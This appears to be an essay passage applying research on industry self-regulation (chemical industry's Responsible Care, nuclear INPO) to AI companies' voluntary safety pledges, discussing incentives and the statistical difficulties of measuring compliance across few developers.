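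Even a company that keeps its voluntary promises may do so to avoid a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this behaviour. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public, but campaigning for it would cost the public 4, for a net gain of 6. If companies voluntarily offer restraint worth slightly more than 6, the campaign is no longer worthwhile and the companies escape the stricter law. Both sides can be better off. As the model predicts, companies cut their toxic releases when the threat of regulation grew, which the researchers measured by the membership of conservation groups.

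A company in this model behaves well because it doesn't want the law, so its good conduct is poor evidence that it would accept the law. The conduct may also end once the law is no longer a threat. Lyon and Maxwell showed in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (2016) that the ratchet effect can also discourage willing companies from regulating themselves.

### What carries over to AI

AI companies face much the same incentives as chemical firms did. Under the Seoul commitments, as in early Responsible Care, each company sets its own thresholds, judges its own compliance and loses little by falling short. King and Lenox found that firms that polluted more were more likely to join Responsible Care, so signing such a pledge isn't by itself evidence of good conduct. If Maxwell and colleagues are right about the threat of law, the accord's signatories will take its audits more seriously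 when they think Congress or the states might otherwise legislate.

The methods used to study Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, are hard to apply to AI developers. More than nine in ten chemical firms stayed out of the programme, whereas most of the leading American AI developers have signed most of the major pledges, which leaves few non-signers for comparison. The government began collecting emissions data two years before Responsible Care started, but nobody keeps a comparable record of the risks that AI models create. Factories pollute every year, while the catastrophes that AI pledges are meant to prevent are rare or have never happened, so researchers can check whether a developer took a precaution more easily than whether it worked.

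AI is closer to nuclear power in its number of companies. After the Three Mile Island accident, American plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police themselves. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who found it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But regulation limited competition between the operators, and the institute could report a bad plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one such case. AI developers compete fiercely, and no American regulator inspects their models the way the commission inspects nuclear plants.

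### Testing a handful of companies

With so few developers, chance alone can hide a real effect. Suppose developers that accept a proposal comply with probability 0.8, and those that refuse it do what it asks anyway with probability 0.5. If five accept and five refuse, at least as many refusers as accepters will comply nearly one time in four. Researchers can enlarge the sample by counting promises instead of companies, as Wang and colleagues did with their 30 indicators, but one company's results tend to move together. If the correlation between any two of a company's indicators is 0.2, 30 indicators provide only about as much information as four or five independent ones.

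Companies also help write the promises they are later judged on. Zuckerberg drafted the White House Accord, and a company that drafts a pledge can fill it with things it already does. To correct for this, an observer should record what each company was doing before it signed and count only the new duties. Suppose a pledge contains ten duties, of which a company already performs seven, and a year later it performs those seven and one more. It has fulfilled 80 per cent of the pledge, but only one of the three duties that required it to change. Counting only new duties misses the benefit of a pledge that stops a company from dropping something it already does. It also requires knowing what the company did before signing, which often only the company knows.

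Refusals are easy to miss because many happen in private. Suppose an official privately tries 20 proposals on a developer that would accept eight of them, and then publishes those eight and two others. The developer appears to accept 80 per cent of proposals when the true figure is 40 per cent. Nobody outside the negotiations knows which companies turned down the Seoul commitments and which never received an invitation.

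Officials could publish each proposal before they consult companies about it, and later publish a log of their meetings. Journalists can sometimes obtain letters under freedom-of-information laws, but those laws don't cover companies' talks with each other or with campaign groups. Companies might speak less frankly if they knew every refusal would become public, and officials would then learn less about what the companies could accept.

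Observers can also interpret the results to fit what they already believe. OpenAI's narrow evaluator agreements can look like proof of bad faith to someone who distrusts the company, or like a cautious start to someone who trusts it. King and Lenox guarded against this by stating two opposing hypotheses, that members would improve faster than non-members and that they would improve more slowly, so the data could count against either. An observer of AI companies could do the same and publish dated predictions. It would also help if the people judging compliance didn't know which companies had accepted a proposal, though this is hard to arrange when a company's name is on every document.

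Even dated predictions can mislead if a forecaster makes dozens and later mentions only the successful ones, so a public register should hold all of them. Producing a useful score would still take years, because only a few promises with clear deadlines come due each year. By then, the companies may have different leaders and much more powerful models.
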